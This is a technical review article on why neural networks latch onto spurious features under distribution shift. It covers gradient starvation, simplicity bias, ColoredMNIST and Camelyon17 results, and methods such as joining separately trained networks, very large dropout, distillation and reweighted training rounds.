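# Training models to learn different features: robustness under distribution shift and the spurious features that remain

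## Spurious features, distribution shift and what a single training run leaves out

Supervised machine learning fits a function, usually a neural network, to labelled examples and applies it to new inputs. The standard theory assumes that the new inputs come from the same probability distribution as the examples. In practice the distribution often changes, for example when a hospital buys another scanner or an ecologist moves a camera to another valley, and accuracy falls. Researchers call this change distribution shift. Test data are in-distribution if they come from the training distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise.

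A standard example of a spurious feature is the background in pictures of cows. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery and colleagues, 2018) showed that recognition systems handled cows correctly on Alpine pastures but missed or misclassified them on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a thought experiment. Most training pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on sand.

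Here, a *feature* is a function of the input that a network computes and a final classifier can use, such as greenness or the outline of a horned animal. Most classifiers end in a linear layer, which computes a score as a weighted sum of features. The features that reach this layer make up the network's *representation*. If Φ(x) is the representation of an input x and w is the vector of final weights, the score is w·Φ(x). The animal's shape is an *invariant feature* because its relation to the label stays the same across distributions. The background is a *spurious feature* because it predicts the label in the training data, but that relation can change in other distributions. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task, so greenness would be an invariant feature for a classifier of pastures.

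Training data often come from several sources, or *environments*, each with its own distribution. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% do in another's, the difference is a sign that the background is unreliable. Ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), discards this information because it pools the examples and minimises the average loss.

A small regression problem from Arjovsky and colleagues shows that more data would not help. The task is to predict Y, which equals its cause X₁ plus noise of variance σ². A third variable, X₂, equals Y plus noise of variance 1. A regression on X₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 in every environment, whatever σ² is. A regression on both variables gives X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1) and X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1), so at σ² = 10 the effect gets 0.91 and the cause 0.09. X₂ is the better predictor on such data,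 and least squares correctly gives it more weight. The regression fails when something other than Y sets X₂, say to a constant of a million, because the predicted Y then becomes far too large.

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on a frozen representation. Its accuracy shows what information a final layer could extract from that representation, whether or not the original network used it. An *output ensemble* averages the predictions of several models. *Worst-group accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the subgroup of test data where it does worst. If 5% of the cows in a test set stand on sand, a model that classifies only by background can score 95% on cows overall but 0% on cows on sand, its worst group.

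### Gradient starvation

In the regression problem, ERM favoured the spurious variable because it predicted better. Neural networks can leave out a feature even when it predicts just as well as the one they use.

The cause lies in the loss function. For a label y of +1 or −1 and a score s, the usual cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−ys)). The magnitude of its slope with respect to the score is 1/(1 + e^(ys)), which is 0.5 when the score is zero and about 0.007 when ys, the margin, reaches 5. Gradient descent adjusts each final-layer weight by summing, over the examples, this slope times the value of the feature. If the model has already used the background to reach a margin of 5 on every training picture, the weight on the animal's shape receives about one seventy-fifth of the update it would have received at the start, even though shape is just as informative as before.

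*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*, using a simplified model in which a feature present in every example of a class starves one present in only a fraction of them. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea to features of unequal strength. They first trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in two dimensions. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When a slight shift of the points opened a gap of 0.1 for a straight line, the network learned to use only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training did not restore the curved boundary, and neither did weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation, a different optimiser or a different architecture.

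For the theorem, Pezeshki and colleagues turned to very wide networks, which behave approximately as linear functions of their parameters. A singular value decomposition splits what such a network can learn into orthogonal features. Each has a strength s and a response z, where z measures how much the network draws on that feature. Write z₂* for the response to feature 2 at the end of training. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

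dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0,

that is, if strengthening the first feature lowers the trained network's response to the second. The inequality holds for two features whenever the first is stronger and the two are coupled through shared examples. The proof is confined to binary classification in this linear regime. *Spectral decoupling*, the remedy that comes out of the analysis, penalises the squared scores instead of the squared weights, and the coupling term then cancels.

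Pezeshki and colleagues note that gradient starvation can help when the dominant feature predicts as well at test time as in training, because a network that leaves out the weaker features has fewer ways to overfit. It becomes a defect when the distribution shifts.

### Simplicity bias and the MNIST-CIFAR task

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which networks learn the simplest feature first. The paper defines a feature's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece, while a feature on which the classes alternate in five bands needs four.

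Their best-known test joins images from two collections, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Images in the first class have a zero above an automobile, and those in the second have a one above a truck, so either half is enough to identify the label. The training set holds 50,000 of these images. To find out which half a trained network depended on, they replaced one half with the corresponding half of a randomly drawn image, so that it no longer carried information about the label, and measured how the network's scores changed.

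Four standard architectures (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) all reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the digits scrambled their scores, while shuffling the photographs barely changed the scores. Yet the photographs are not hard to learn, since GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy on them when the digits were absent.

In a synthetic version of the task with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each fully predictive, the networks still used only the simple one. In another version, the simple feature could support at most 95% accuracy, while every complex feature supported 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature and reached only about 95%, although the same networks reached 100% on the complex features alone. The bias can therefore reduce accuracy even without distribution shift. Averaging the outputs of independently trained networks did not fix this, because they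 all relied on the simplest feature and their average was as insensitive to the complex ones as each member.

These datasets were built to expose the bias, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that it extends further. The shuffling test measures only what the final score depends on, so a linear probe might still find traces of the photograph in the representation. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) addresses a related question. It repeats the MNIST-CIFAR experiment with CIFAR-10 labels, finds the same reliance on digits, and reports that OOD accuracy does not rise late in training. In its theory, a network that can fit the training set with simple features alone loses the other features its random initial weights happened to provide, and the experiments give this some support. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani,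 Batra and colleagues objected that earlier demonstrations needed semi-synthetic data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They rigorously defined the bias for networks with one hidden layer and established the effect there.

### Recent theory: why the shortcut comes first

Much of the earlier theory relied on linearising the network or training one layer at a time for its proofs. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a two-layer network without either simplification. They trained it with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small batches of data. Each input is a string of d values, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ (the exclusive-or, or XOR). The third value is the spurious feature, which equals the label except in a minority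 of examples, and the remaining values are noise.

The third value is informative about the label by itself, but neither of the first two is. Early in training, the weights on the spurious feature and on the XOR signal both grow geometrically. The spurious feature's weight also grows by a steady additive term, which is larger than the signal's by a factor of about √d (ignoring logarithmic factors), so the model learns the spurious feature first. This leads to starvation, in which the majority examples acquire large margins, their gradients shrink exponentially, and the growth of the signal stalls. If the minority's share of the examples falls faster than 1/log d as d grows, accuracy on the majority tends to 1 and accuracy on the minority tends to 0. This happens with roughly the amount of data that would be enough to learn XOR if the third value were uninformative.

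When the minority is larger, its examples push the spurious weight back down, because the shortcut gets them wrong and their gradients stay large. In simulations with 100 dimensions, several neurons then learned the XOR signal around step 500, and the network divided into one group of neurons for the signal and another for the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar have a proof only for an idealised single neuron in this case, but the simulations show that a network can learn the invariant feature and still keep the spurious one.

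A related conclusion follows from a statistical argument that does not depend on the order of learning. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied linear regression on inputs with a core part (such as a boat) and a correlated background (such as blue water), where the label depends only on the core. They measured spurious reliance by replacing the core with an unrelated one and testing how closely the output still followed the original label. With no penalty on the weights and enough data, expected reliance is zero. A ridge penalty, which penalises squared weights, often improves test accuracy but also makes the model rely on the background. The penalty that minimises in-distribution test loss lies in a range where reliance is positive and increases with the penalty. Tuning the penalty on data like the training data will therefore select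 a model that relies partly on the background, which is the right choice as long as the data distribution stays the same.

### ColoredMNIST, WILDS and Camelyon17

Two test sets recur throughout this literature, and they shift in different ways.

In *ColoredMNIST*, a dataset from Arjovsky and colleagues, the task is to predict whether a digit is below five. They flip the correct label in 25% of the images, so a classifier that uses only the digit cannot expect to exceed 75% accuracy. They then colour each digit red or green. The colour matches the final label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but the correlation reverses in the test environment, where they match in only 10%.

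In training, the digit points to the right label 75% of the time, while colour does so 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Even an ideal classifier given both would therefore follow colour whenever the two disagree. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training but 17.1% at test, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. When trained on greyscale images, where it had no colour to use, it scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% at test.

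The other test set belongs to *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled it because robustness to artificial shifts, such as recoloured digits, may not carry over to natural ones. In some of the datasets, models are tested on sources absent from training, such as new camera traps, and in others on subgroups that were included in training. On the dataset of online comments, for example, ERM detects toxicity with 92.2% accuracy on average but 56.0% on the worst demographic group. WILDS cannot be used to estimate how often shifts reduce performance, because it includes only shifts that caused a clear drop. Several shifts in product and restaurant reviews were excluded because the drop was modest.

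*Camelyon17* is the WILDS dataset on tumours. Its inputs are small patches from 50 microscope slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals, and the label records whether the centre of the patch contains tumour tissue. Three hospitals supply the training data. A fourth serves for validation, which here means choosing settings and deciding when to stop. The fifth is the test hospital, and Koh and colleagues picked it because its patches looked the most distinctive. They trained the same network by ERM ten times from different random seeds:

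| Source of the evaluation patches | Patches | Mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| The three training hospitals | 33,560 | 93.2% (5.2) |
| Fourth hospital (validation) | 34,904 | 84.9% (3.1) |
| Fifth hospital (test) | 85,054 | 70.3% (6.4) |

Moving one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the slides are not simply harder. The hospitals differ mainly in the stain that laboratories apply to the tissue. Each hospital contributes equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, so a hospital's stain does not predict the label as colour does in ColoredMNIST, and there is no such correlation to reverse at test time. More likely, the model learned a feature, perhaps a threshold on some shade, that separates tumour from normal tissue under three stains but fails under a fifth.

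A pathologist who wanted a working classifier would vary the stain colours in the training images, and earlier work closed the gap that way on a variant of the data. Camelyon17 is useful here for testing general methods that don't rely on knowing that the stain is the problem. Its results need careful interpretation because they vary widely between seeds, and accuracy at the fourth hospital does not reliably predict which runs will do well at the fifth. Some users also change the split, so figures under the same dataset name are not always comparable. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025), for example, trains on two of the three training hospitals and takes its in-distribution results from the third.

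If one run learns too few features, more can be obtained, for instance by combining the representations of several separately trained networks. On MNIST-CIFAR, this would help if at least one network learned features of the photographs. On ColoredMNIST, it would not be enough, because a final layer trained by ERM on the same data would still achieve the lowest training loss by relying on colour, even with digit features available. Selecting the digit features requires a further criterion, such as an OOD objective, which is a training loss that uses several environments to favour invariant features.

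Some methods choose between features by assuming that the second-easiest to learn is the right one. ColoredMNIST was built so that this is true. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2022) introduced a variant in which the digit predicts the label better than colour does, and those methods failed on it. A feature can differ from the first one learned and be just as spurious. Training only for different features gives no information about which of them will survive a shift. This raises the questions of how much of what such training adds is spurious and when that does harm.

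## Joining the features of separately trained networks

A simple way to get more features than one training run provides is to repeat the run and keep all the results. Zhang and Bottou (2023), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, test this idea with a method they call CAT. They train the same network n times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which controls such things as the initial weights and the order of the examples. They then discard each network's final layer, freeze the rest, join the n representations end to end and train a linear classifier on the result. A ResNet50, a standard image network, produces 2,048 features before its final layer, so ten ResNet50s give 20,480.

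Zhang and Bottou acknowledge that networks that differ in architecture, settings or training data would probably supply more variety, but they left these differences out to study training itself. If runs that differ only in their seed end up with different useful features, the data and the architecture supported all of those features and each run missed some. A *rich representation* is one with more usable features than the training task alone requires.

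### When two representations carry the same information

To say what one representation has that another lacks, Zhang and Bottou needed a measure of content. The obvious candidate, mutual information with the label, does not work, because the raw pixels already have as much of it as any representation can. What the pixels lack is a form that a linear classifier can use. The paper therefore measures a representation Φ by the lowest average loss that any linear classifier can reach with it on a distribution P:

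C\*_P(Φ) = min over w of E[ℓ(w·Φ(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

The loss ℓ has to be convex, as cross-entropy is. Adding features can never raise this cost, because the classifier can give them zero weight. Two representations carry *equivalent information* on P if joining them improves on neither:

C\*_P(Φ₁) = C\*_P(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) = C\*_P(Φ₂).

Equal losses alone would not be enough. Two features that are each right 90% of the time, but make their mistakes independently, give the same loss when used separately. A classifier that uses both reaches a lower loss because it can give a high score where they agree and a score near zero where they disagree.

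Now suppose that training were ideal, so that it found the best possible representation for P with no limit on the number of features. Any two such representations carry equivalent information on P, because joining them cannot raise the loss, and cannot lower it either since each was already the best possible. By a companion theorem, if two representations carry equivalent information, an output ensemble that averages their optimal classifiers has exactly the same loss as either classifier alone. So on test data from the training distribution, neither CAT nor an output ensemble can improve on a single ideally trained network.

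Real networks are not ideal, and ensembles of them usually do help a little, though how much may depend on the size of the networks. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2025) studies regression on random features with more parameters than the data require. It proves that an infinite ensemble of such models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model, and that finite ensembles quickly approach a single model with the same total number of parameters. Random features are fixed in advance, so the result does not show what happens when each network learns its own features.

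Both of Zhang and Bottou's theorems concern the training distribution P and stop applying when the distribution changes, as MNIST-CIFAR illustrates. One representation might contain only a digit detector, and another only a detector for automobiles and trucks. On P, either can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so they carry equivalent information and joining them gains nothing. On a distribution Q where the digit is random, the lowest achievable loss with the digit representation rises to log 2, the loss of a coin toss, while the lowest achievable loss with the other stays near zero. Training on P gives no reason to prefer one to the other, and only the joined representation is certain to be useful on Q.

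### Transfer from ImageNet

The main experiment pretrained networks on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and then fitted linear probes for other tasks. The hardest of these was iNaturalist18, which consists of photographs of plants and animals labelled by species. All figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Network | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist18 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
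|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet50 | 23.5M | 75.6 | 37.9 | 73.2 | 90.6 |
| One ResNet50, four times as wide | 375M | 78.5 | 38.7 | 74.8 | 92.1 |
| Four ResNet50 branches, trained jointly | 94M | 75.6 | 41.9 | 74.1 | 90.6 |
| Four ResNet50s, trained separately | 94M | 78.2 | 46.6 | 78.2 | 93.1 |
| Ten ResNet50s, trained separately | 235M | 78.4 | 49.7 | 79.6 | 93.8 |

On ImageNet, the accuracies of the wide network and the two CAT networks are within about 0.3 points, much as the theory predicts for large, well-trained models. On iNaturalist18, the ten joined networks are 11 points more accurate than the wide one and have fewer parameters. The pattern also held for ResNet152, a deeper network. Joining ten copies raised its accuracy from 39.7% to 52.7% on iNaturalist18, but only from 77.9% to 80.2% on ImageNet.

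The comparison between four branches trained jointly and four trained separately is the most informative, because the two have the same architecture and number of parameters. To see what went wrong in joint training, Zhang and Bottou fitted a linear classifier to each branch and measured its accuracy on the ImageNet training images. One branch reached 74.3%, while the other three reached 9.3%, 1.0% and 0.4%. Guessing would give 0.1%. This looks like gradient starvation on the scale of whole networks, in which the other branches receive little gradient once one has reduced the loss. Zhang and Bottou also attribute the imbalance to the dynamics of optimisation, though they did not isolate the cause. The weak branches may still have contributed something, since the joint network beat a single ResNet50 by four points on iNaturalist18.

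Jointly trained branches sometimes outperform separately trained networks. In an appendix, the paper repeats the comparison using SimSiam, which learns from unlabelled images by making the representations of two altered copies of an image agree. After pretraining on CIFAR-10, four jointly trained branches scored 64.4% on CIFAR-100, and four separate networks scored 63.1%. With only two of each, the joint branches scored 55.7% and the separate networks 59.4%. The evidence for separate training is therefore strongest when training with labels, where one good set of features is enough to reach a low loss.

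*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) later reproduced the main effect, finding that CAT beat a larger single network on OOD probes. For images, an explicit penalty on similarity did even better.

### Features that training finds and then drops

A single training run might never find a feature, or might find it and later lose it. Zhang and Bottou looked for evidence of the second possibility by saving one network at five points during a long run and joining the snapshots. The run used a high learning rate of 0.8, which kept the weights changing. They tested the joined snapshots on few-shot classification, in which a new classifier must separate five unfamiliar classes after seeing one labelled example of each. On CUB, a dataset of bird species, the best single snapshot scored 65.6%, the joined snapshots 73.7% and five separately trained networks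 76.2%. On miniImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet, the scores were 55.7%, 62.9% and 63.6%.

Zhang and Bottou conclude that the run discovered diverse features and abandoned them instead of accumulating them. That is plausible, but some of the gain could come from reducing noise. A network stopped mid-training at a high learning rate is noisy, and joining several snapshots would smooth out the noise even if they all contained the same features. Consistent with this, the best snapshot on CUB scored below an ordinary training run, which reached 69.2%.

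The weight-decay experiment is simpler and compares networks trained with and without weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step and is a standard way to improve in-distribution accuracy. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 reached 94.9% with weight decay and 91.4% without it. When a linear probe used the same features to classify CIFAR-100, accuracy was 29.2% with weight decay and 49.7% without. When the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and probed on CIFAR-10, weight decay raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 70.4% to 76.8% and lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 78.9% to 75.9%. How much transfer accuracy falls depends on the pair of tasks, since training on ten classes does much less to preserve the distinctions needed to separate a hundred.

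*These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For* (Yang, Zhang and Bottou, 2025) explains why weight decay, a penalty on the weights, should remove features. In the final layer, weight decay spreads the weight over all available features, because many small weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight. But in the inner layers, it quickly prunes any feature that is not reducing the training error. The paper adds that early stopping and large gradient descent steps also favour sparse representations.

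More varied training data does not always make a network learn more features, as a small example from Yang and colleagues shows. Suppose a network can compute only two features, φ₁ and φ₂. Positive examples lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and negative examples at (0, 1) and (0, −1). No straight line separates these four points, so the best linear classifier misclassifies the point with the fewest examples. If that point is (−1, 0), the rule "positive when φ₁ exceeds ½" classifies the other three correctly without using φ₂, so a network biased towards sparsity will drop φ₂.

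In one task from the training mixture, the negative examples all lie at (0, 1) and the positive ones at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). φ₂ solves this task perfectly. A new linear classifier that has only φ₁ cannot, because the negative examples sit at zero with positive ones on either side. The network therefore lacks the feature it needs for the task, despite having seen unlimited data from it. The example depends on a strict bias towards sparsity and on a mixture that the network cannot fit completely. Yang and colleagues argue that large pretraining mixtures usually meet the second condition. Their proposed remedy is again to combine several models, which improved the transfer accuracy of a ResNet by 9% without additional pretraining compute.

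### Fine-tuning without losing the gain

Most users *fine-tune* a pretrained network, which means they continue training all its weights on the new task instead of keeping them frozen. Fine-tuning removed nearly all the benefit of CAT. On iNaturalist18, a single fine-tuned ResNet50 scored 64.2%, and ten joined networks, fine-tuned together as one, scored 64.4%.

Zhang and Bottou's explanation is that fine-tuning is itself a single training run, so it impoverishes a rich representation as any other run would. They replaced it with *two-stage fine-tuning*, which fine-tunes each of the n networks separately on the new task, then freezes their features and joins them under a new linear classifier. Ten networks scored 69.1% this way and four scored 68.4%, ahead of the 67.0% of the fine-tuned wide network with 375 million parameters. The procedure also worked at a much larger scale. Four networks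 of different sizes, pretrained on a billion Instagram images and with 2.3 billion parameters in total, reached 85.5% on ImageNet, compared with 85.8% for the largest single model of that family, which has 10 billion parameters.

Part of this gain is probably an ordinary ensemble effect. The new classifier is initially an output ensemble, because it starts from the average of the n fine-tuned classifiers, and in the ResNet50 experiments it trains for only one pass over the data. Ensembles of the fine-tuned networks did almost as well as the full procedure. Zhang and Bottou acknowledge that the result is somewhat surprising, since separate fine-tuning should also reduce the richness of each network.

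*Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) gave an earlier, different account of the damage. Fine-tuning usually begins with a random final layer. While that layer is still wrong, its errors also change the layers below, distorting features that were already good. Kumar et al. proved in a simplified model that this raises OOD error. They proposed fitting a linear probe first and then fine-tuning the whole network, which gave 1% better in-distribution accuracy and 10% better OOD accuracy than full fine-tuning. The two explanations are compatible, and both remedies protect features from a period of training in which the loss does not penalize losing them.

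### Very large dropout

Training ten networks takes ten times as much compute as training one. In *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout*, Zhang and Bottou (2024) tried to get a similar benefit from one fine-tuning run. *Dropout* sets a random selection of features to zero at each training step and scales up the rest to compensate. Practitioners commonly remove up to half of the features, but Zhang and Bottou removed 90% of those entering the final layer, which leaves about 205 of a ResNet50's 2,048.

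Ordinary training discards features that add nothing when all the others are present, even if they would help when some of the others were missing. With 90% dropout, most features are missing at every step, and a different set is missing each time. The classifier therefore cannot rely on a few strong features and has to spread its weight over everything that predicts the label.

They tested the method on four image collections, each divided into four parts that differ in style or location. PACS, for example, has photographs of dogs and elephants in one part and sketches of them in another. They fine-tuned on three parts, tested on the fourth, and chose all settings by in-distribution accuracy. Averaged over the collections, a ResNet50 scored 72.0% after plain fine-tuning, 72.9% as an ensemble of checkpoints from one run, and 74.0% with very large dropout. Adding ensembling to dropout gained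 only another 0.6 points. A large vision transformer gained less, going from 70.5% to 71.4%, and did not improve on one of the four collections.

The method cannot replace CAT, because it works only on a network that already has rich features. When Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet50 from random weights, the best dropout rate was about zero, and rates above 50% reduced accuracy both in and out of distribution. Building a new feature requires coordinated changes across many layers, which heavy dropout disrupts. Fine-tuning changes the weights so little that it is almost like fitting a linear model to features already present somewhere in the network, and dropout does not disrupt that. They also compared two networks pretrained on the same ImageNet photographs. Dropout raised the average from 70.0% to 70.6% with simple pretraining, and from 72.0% to 74.0% when the pretraining images were heavily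 altered at random, which should produce richer features. Better pretraining alone therefore raised the average by 2.0 points, compared with 0.6 points from applying dropout to the poorer network.

In a linear model, heavy dropout acts much like a penalty on squared weights. In Bombari and Mondelli's analysis of ridge regression, such a penalty made the model rely partly on the background, which is a reason for caution about heavy dropout. A method that spreads weight over every predictive feature will put some of it on spurious ones.

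### Distilling several networks into one

CAT also requires a lot of computation after training, since every prediction takes a pass through all n networks. *Distillation* reduces this computation by training one new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of others, its teachers. In Zhang and Bottou's version, the student has one body and n final layers, each of which has to match the outputs of a different teacher. If the teachers rely on different features, the student's body needs all of those features to match them.

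How much of the gain from joining networks remains after distillation depends on the task. For few-shot classification on CUB, a ResNet18 distilled from five networks scored 76.2%, the same as the five networks joined. In the SimSiam experiment on CIFAR-100, a single network scored 55.3%, ten joined networks scored 66.2%, and a network distilled from the ten scored 61.4%, so roughly half the gain remained. After ordinary fine-tuning on iNaturalist18, a network distilled from five others scored 64.2%, no better than a ResNet50 trained in the usual way.

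A student distilled from several teachers may not learn all their features, because teachers that use different features can still give identical outputs on the training data. In MNIST-CIFAR, one teacher could rely on digits and another on photographs, and a student could match both by learning the digits alone. The teachers' differences show only in examples on which they disagree, so for Camelyon17, Zhang and Bottou balanced the distillation data between examples on which all the teachers agreed and examples on which they did not.

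### Results on Camelyon17

In the transfer experiments, the final classifier always learned from labelled examples of the new task. Camelyon17 is a stricter test, because the classifier sees no labelled examples from the test hospital. Zhang and Bottou compared CAT and distillation with Bonsai, the method from *Rich Feature Construction*, which trains in rounds and reweights the data so that each round must find features the earlier ones missed. The figures below are for a final layer trained by ERM, with settings chosen on the training hospitals, over five repetitions:

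| Representation | Accuracy at the fifth hospital (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| One network | 66.6% (9.8) |
| 2 networks joined | 74.3% (8.0) |
| 5 networks joined | 75.0% (2.7) |
| 20 networks joined | 76.5% (0.5) |
| 2 networks distilled | 66.9% (4.8) |
| 5 networks distilled | 69.9% (6.9) |
| 20 networks distilled | 73.2% (2.3) |
| Bonsai, two rounds | 78.2% (2.6) |

Twenty joined networks scored about ten points higher than the average single network. That gain is roughly one standard deviation of the single-network results, so a lucky single run can do as well. The practical advantage of joining is that results become more consistent, with the standard deviation falling from 9.8 points to 0.5. With only two networks, results still vary too widely for five repetitions to establish much.

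After two rounds, Bonsai led twenty joined networks by 1.7 points, but this is less than Bonsai's own standard deviation, so the ranking is tentative. The difference in efficiency is clearer, since two rounds of deliberately searching for new features achieved at least as much as twenty random seeds. Zhang and Bottou take the result as a reason to look for better ways of producing diversity.

Training the final layer with VREx, an OOD objective that penalises differences in loss between environments, gave 76.4% for the twenty joined networks, against 76.5% for ERM. On this dataset, having more features mattered far more than how the final layer weighted them. That fits the shift, in which the hospital does not predict the label.

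### Large learning rates and compressible networks

CAT's results suggest that robust networks need many features, including redundant ones. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, reported results that seem to conflict with this. They trained single networks at different learning rates on data with a spurious feature. High rates produced networks that relied less on that feature and still worked after many of their neurons were removed.

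In their version of ColoredMNIST, unlike the one by Arjovsky and colleagues, the digit always determines the label. Colour agrees with the label in 97.5% of training images, but this link does not hold in the test set. A ResNet18's test accuracy ranged from 68.3% to 91.5% as the learning rate varied between 0.001 and 0.25, with higher rates doing better. To measure compressibility, they deleted between 10% and 90% of a network's neurons and recorded the share of its test accuracy that remained. That measure ranged from 0.25 to 0.77. On a version of MNIST-CIFAR in which the digits were wrong for 10% of the training images, accuracy on the photographs ranged from 26.2% to 47.5%. The effect was weaker on photographs of faces, where a pretrained transformer's worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%.

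The proposed mechanism depends on the same loss function that causes gradient starvation. Early in training, the network relies on colour, so it classifies most images correctly and gets the few where colour and digit disagree wrong. A large learning rate makes the scores grow fast. Suppose that every score has size k, with the wrong sign on 2.5% of the images. At k = 1, those images account for about 10% of the total loss. At k = 5, the loss is almost zero on a correctly classified image and about 5 on a misclassified one, so the misclassified images account for 95% of the total. The gradient then comes almost entirely from images on which colour fails, which makes the network rely less on colour. With a small learning rate this effect stays weak, and the network can keep relying on colour and memorise the exceptions. Consistent with this account, Barsbey and colleagues found that test accuracy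 rose with the exceptions' peak share of the loss during training.

The finding is compatible with Zhang and Bottou's because the two groups tested representations differently. In Barsbey and colleagues' tests, the task stays the same and only the shortcut stops working. One good invariant feature is enough for that, so a compact network that has one will pass. Transfer to thousands of unfamiliar species requires features that the original task did not, and a compact representation is likely to lack them. The snapshot experiment fits both results, because a network trained at a high learning rate learned many features over the run but kept few at any one time. Sparsity does not appear to have made the networks robust. As Barsbey and colleagues raised the learning rate, accuracy and compressibility improved before the activations became sparser.

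The mechanism needs training examples on which the shortcut fails. The original MNIST-CIFAR data has none, since the digit always predicts the label correctly, so a high learning rate would have nothing to amplify. Still, if the learning rate alone can change accuracy by 20 points or more, as these results suggest, a single network trained at one conventional setting may be a weak baseline for methods meant to improve robustness.

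### The case for keeping every feature

Zhang and Bottou conclude from their results that "premature feature selection is not a smart way to prepare for distribution changes." Nobody can know before the distribution changes which features will be informative afterwards, and the training data cannot show this because the extra features are redundant on those data. It therefore seems wise to keep them all.

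The argument is strongest when labelled examples of the new distribution will be available. If a linear probe is fitted on Q, an extra feature can never raise the optimal cost C\*_Q, although the probe may overfit when there are few examples. This guarantee does not hold for a classifier whose weights are fitted on P. Adding a feature lowers or preserves its loss on P, but may raise its loss on Q if the feature is spurious.

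In ColoredMNIST, the correlation between colour and label reverses at test, so a final layer fitted to the training data follows colour and fails. A final layer fitted to labelled images from the test environment can reverse the weight on colour and reach 90% accuracy, well above the 75% that the digit alone supports. Good results in transfer to new tasks are therefore weak evidence that a model resists a reversed shortcut.

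Even with new labels, a linear probe can only use the features a network has after pretraining. Yang and colleagues cite experiments on networks pretrained on data in which a spurious feature agreed with the label 99% of the time. Linear probes fitted to balanced data reached 81% on MNIST-CIFAR, whereas networks trained directly on balanced data reached 90%. Joining features from separate runs could close such a gap only if some seeds learned features that others missed, and Shah and colleagues' networks all relied on the digits. Zhang and Bottou's CAT experiments include no dataset with a reversed shortcut, so they don't show how much spurious information the joined features carry or how a final layer would use it.

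## Training in rounds on what earlier rounds got wrong

Changing the random seed leaves it to chance whether the next network learns anything new. A more deliberate method is to train the next network with more weight on the examples the previous one got wrong. This idea comes from *boosting*, a family of methods from the 1990s. AdaBoost, the best known of them, trains a sequence of simple classifiers. After each one, it reweights the training data so that the misclassified examples carry half of the total weight. The classifier it has just trained does no better than chance on the reweighted data, so the next one has to rely on something else. The final prediction is a vote in which the more accurate classifiers count for more.

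Bonsai and FeAT apply similar reweighting to deep networks, but without the vote, which would favour an accurate shortcut. They collect the features from all the rounds in one representation and train a new final layer on it.

Just Train Twice is a simpler related method that keeps only the last model. *Corner Cases* (2025) describes it as training a network by ERM, repeating the misclassified images several times in the training set, and training again. Methods like this use a network's mistakes in place of labels that identify the examples without the shortcut. They assume, as *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) states, that a model influenced by a spurious correlation will misclassify the examples where the correlation is absent. This assumption fits ColoredMNIST well but Camelyon17 less well, because a hospital's stain does not predict the label in Camelyon17, and a misclassified patch may be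 ambiguous or mislabelled.

### How a lower loss proves that a feature is new

Suppose that earlier rounds have produced a representation Φₖ and that the training data are divided into groups D₁, D₂ and so on. The cost of group i is

Cᵢ(Φ, w) = average of ℓ(y, w·Φ(x)) over the examples in Dᵢ,

where ℓ is a convex loss such as cross-entropy. Zhang and colleagues first look for the mixture of groups on which the old features do worst:

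R = max over λ of min over w of Σᵢ λᵢ Cᵢ(Φₖ, w).

The mixture weights λᵢ are positive and sum to 1. Write λ\* for the hardest mixture. The next step trains a whole network, features included, on that mixture:

R′ = min over w and Φ of Σᵢ λᵢ\* Cᵢ(Φ, w).

R is the lowest loss any final layer can reach on λ\* with the old features. So if R′ is lower than R, the new network must contain a feature that no weighted sum of the old ones can reproduce.

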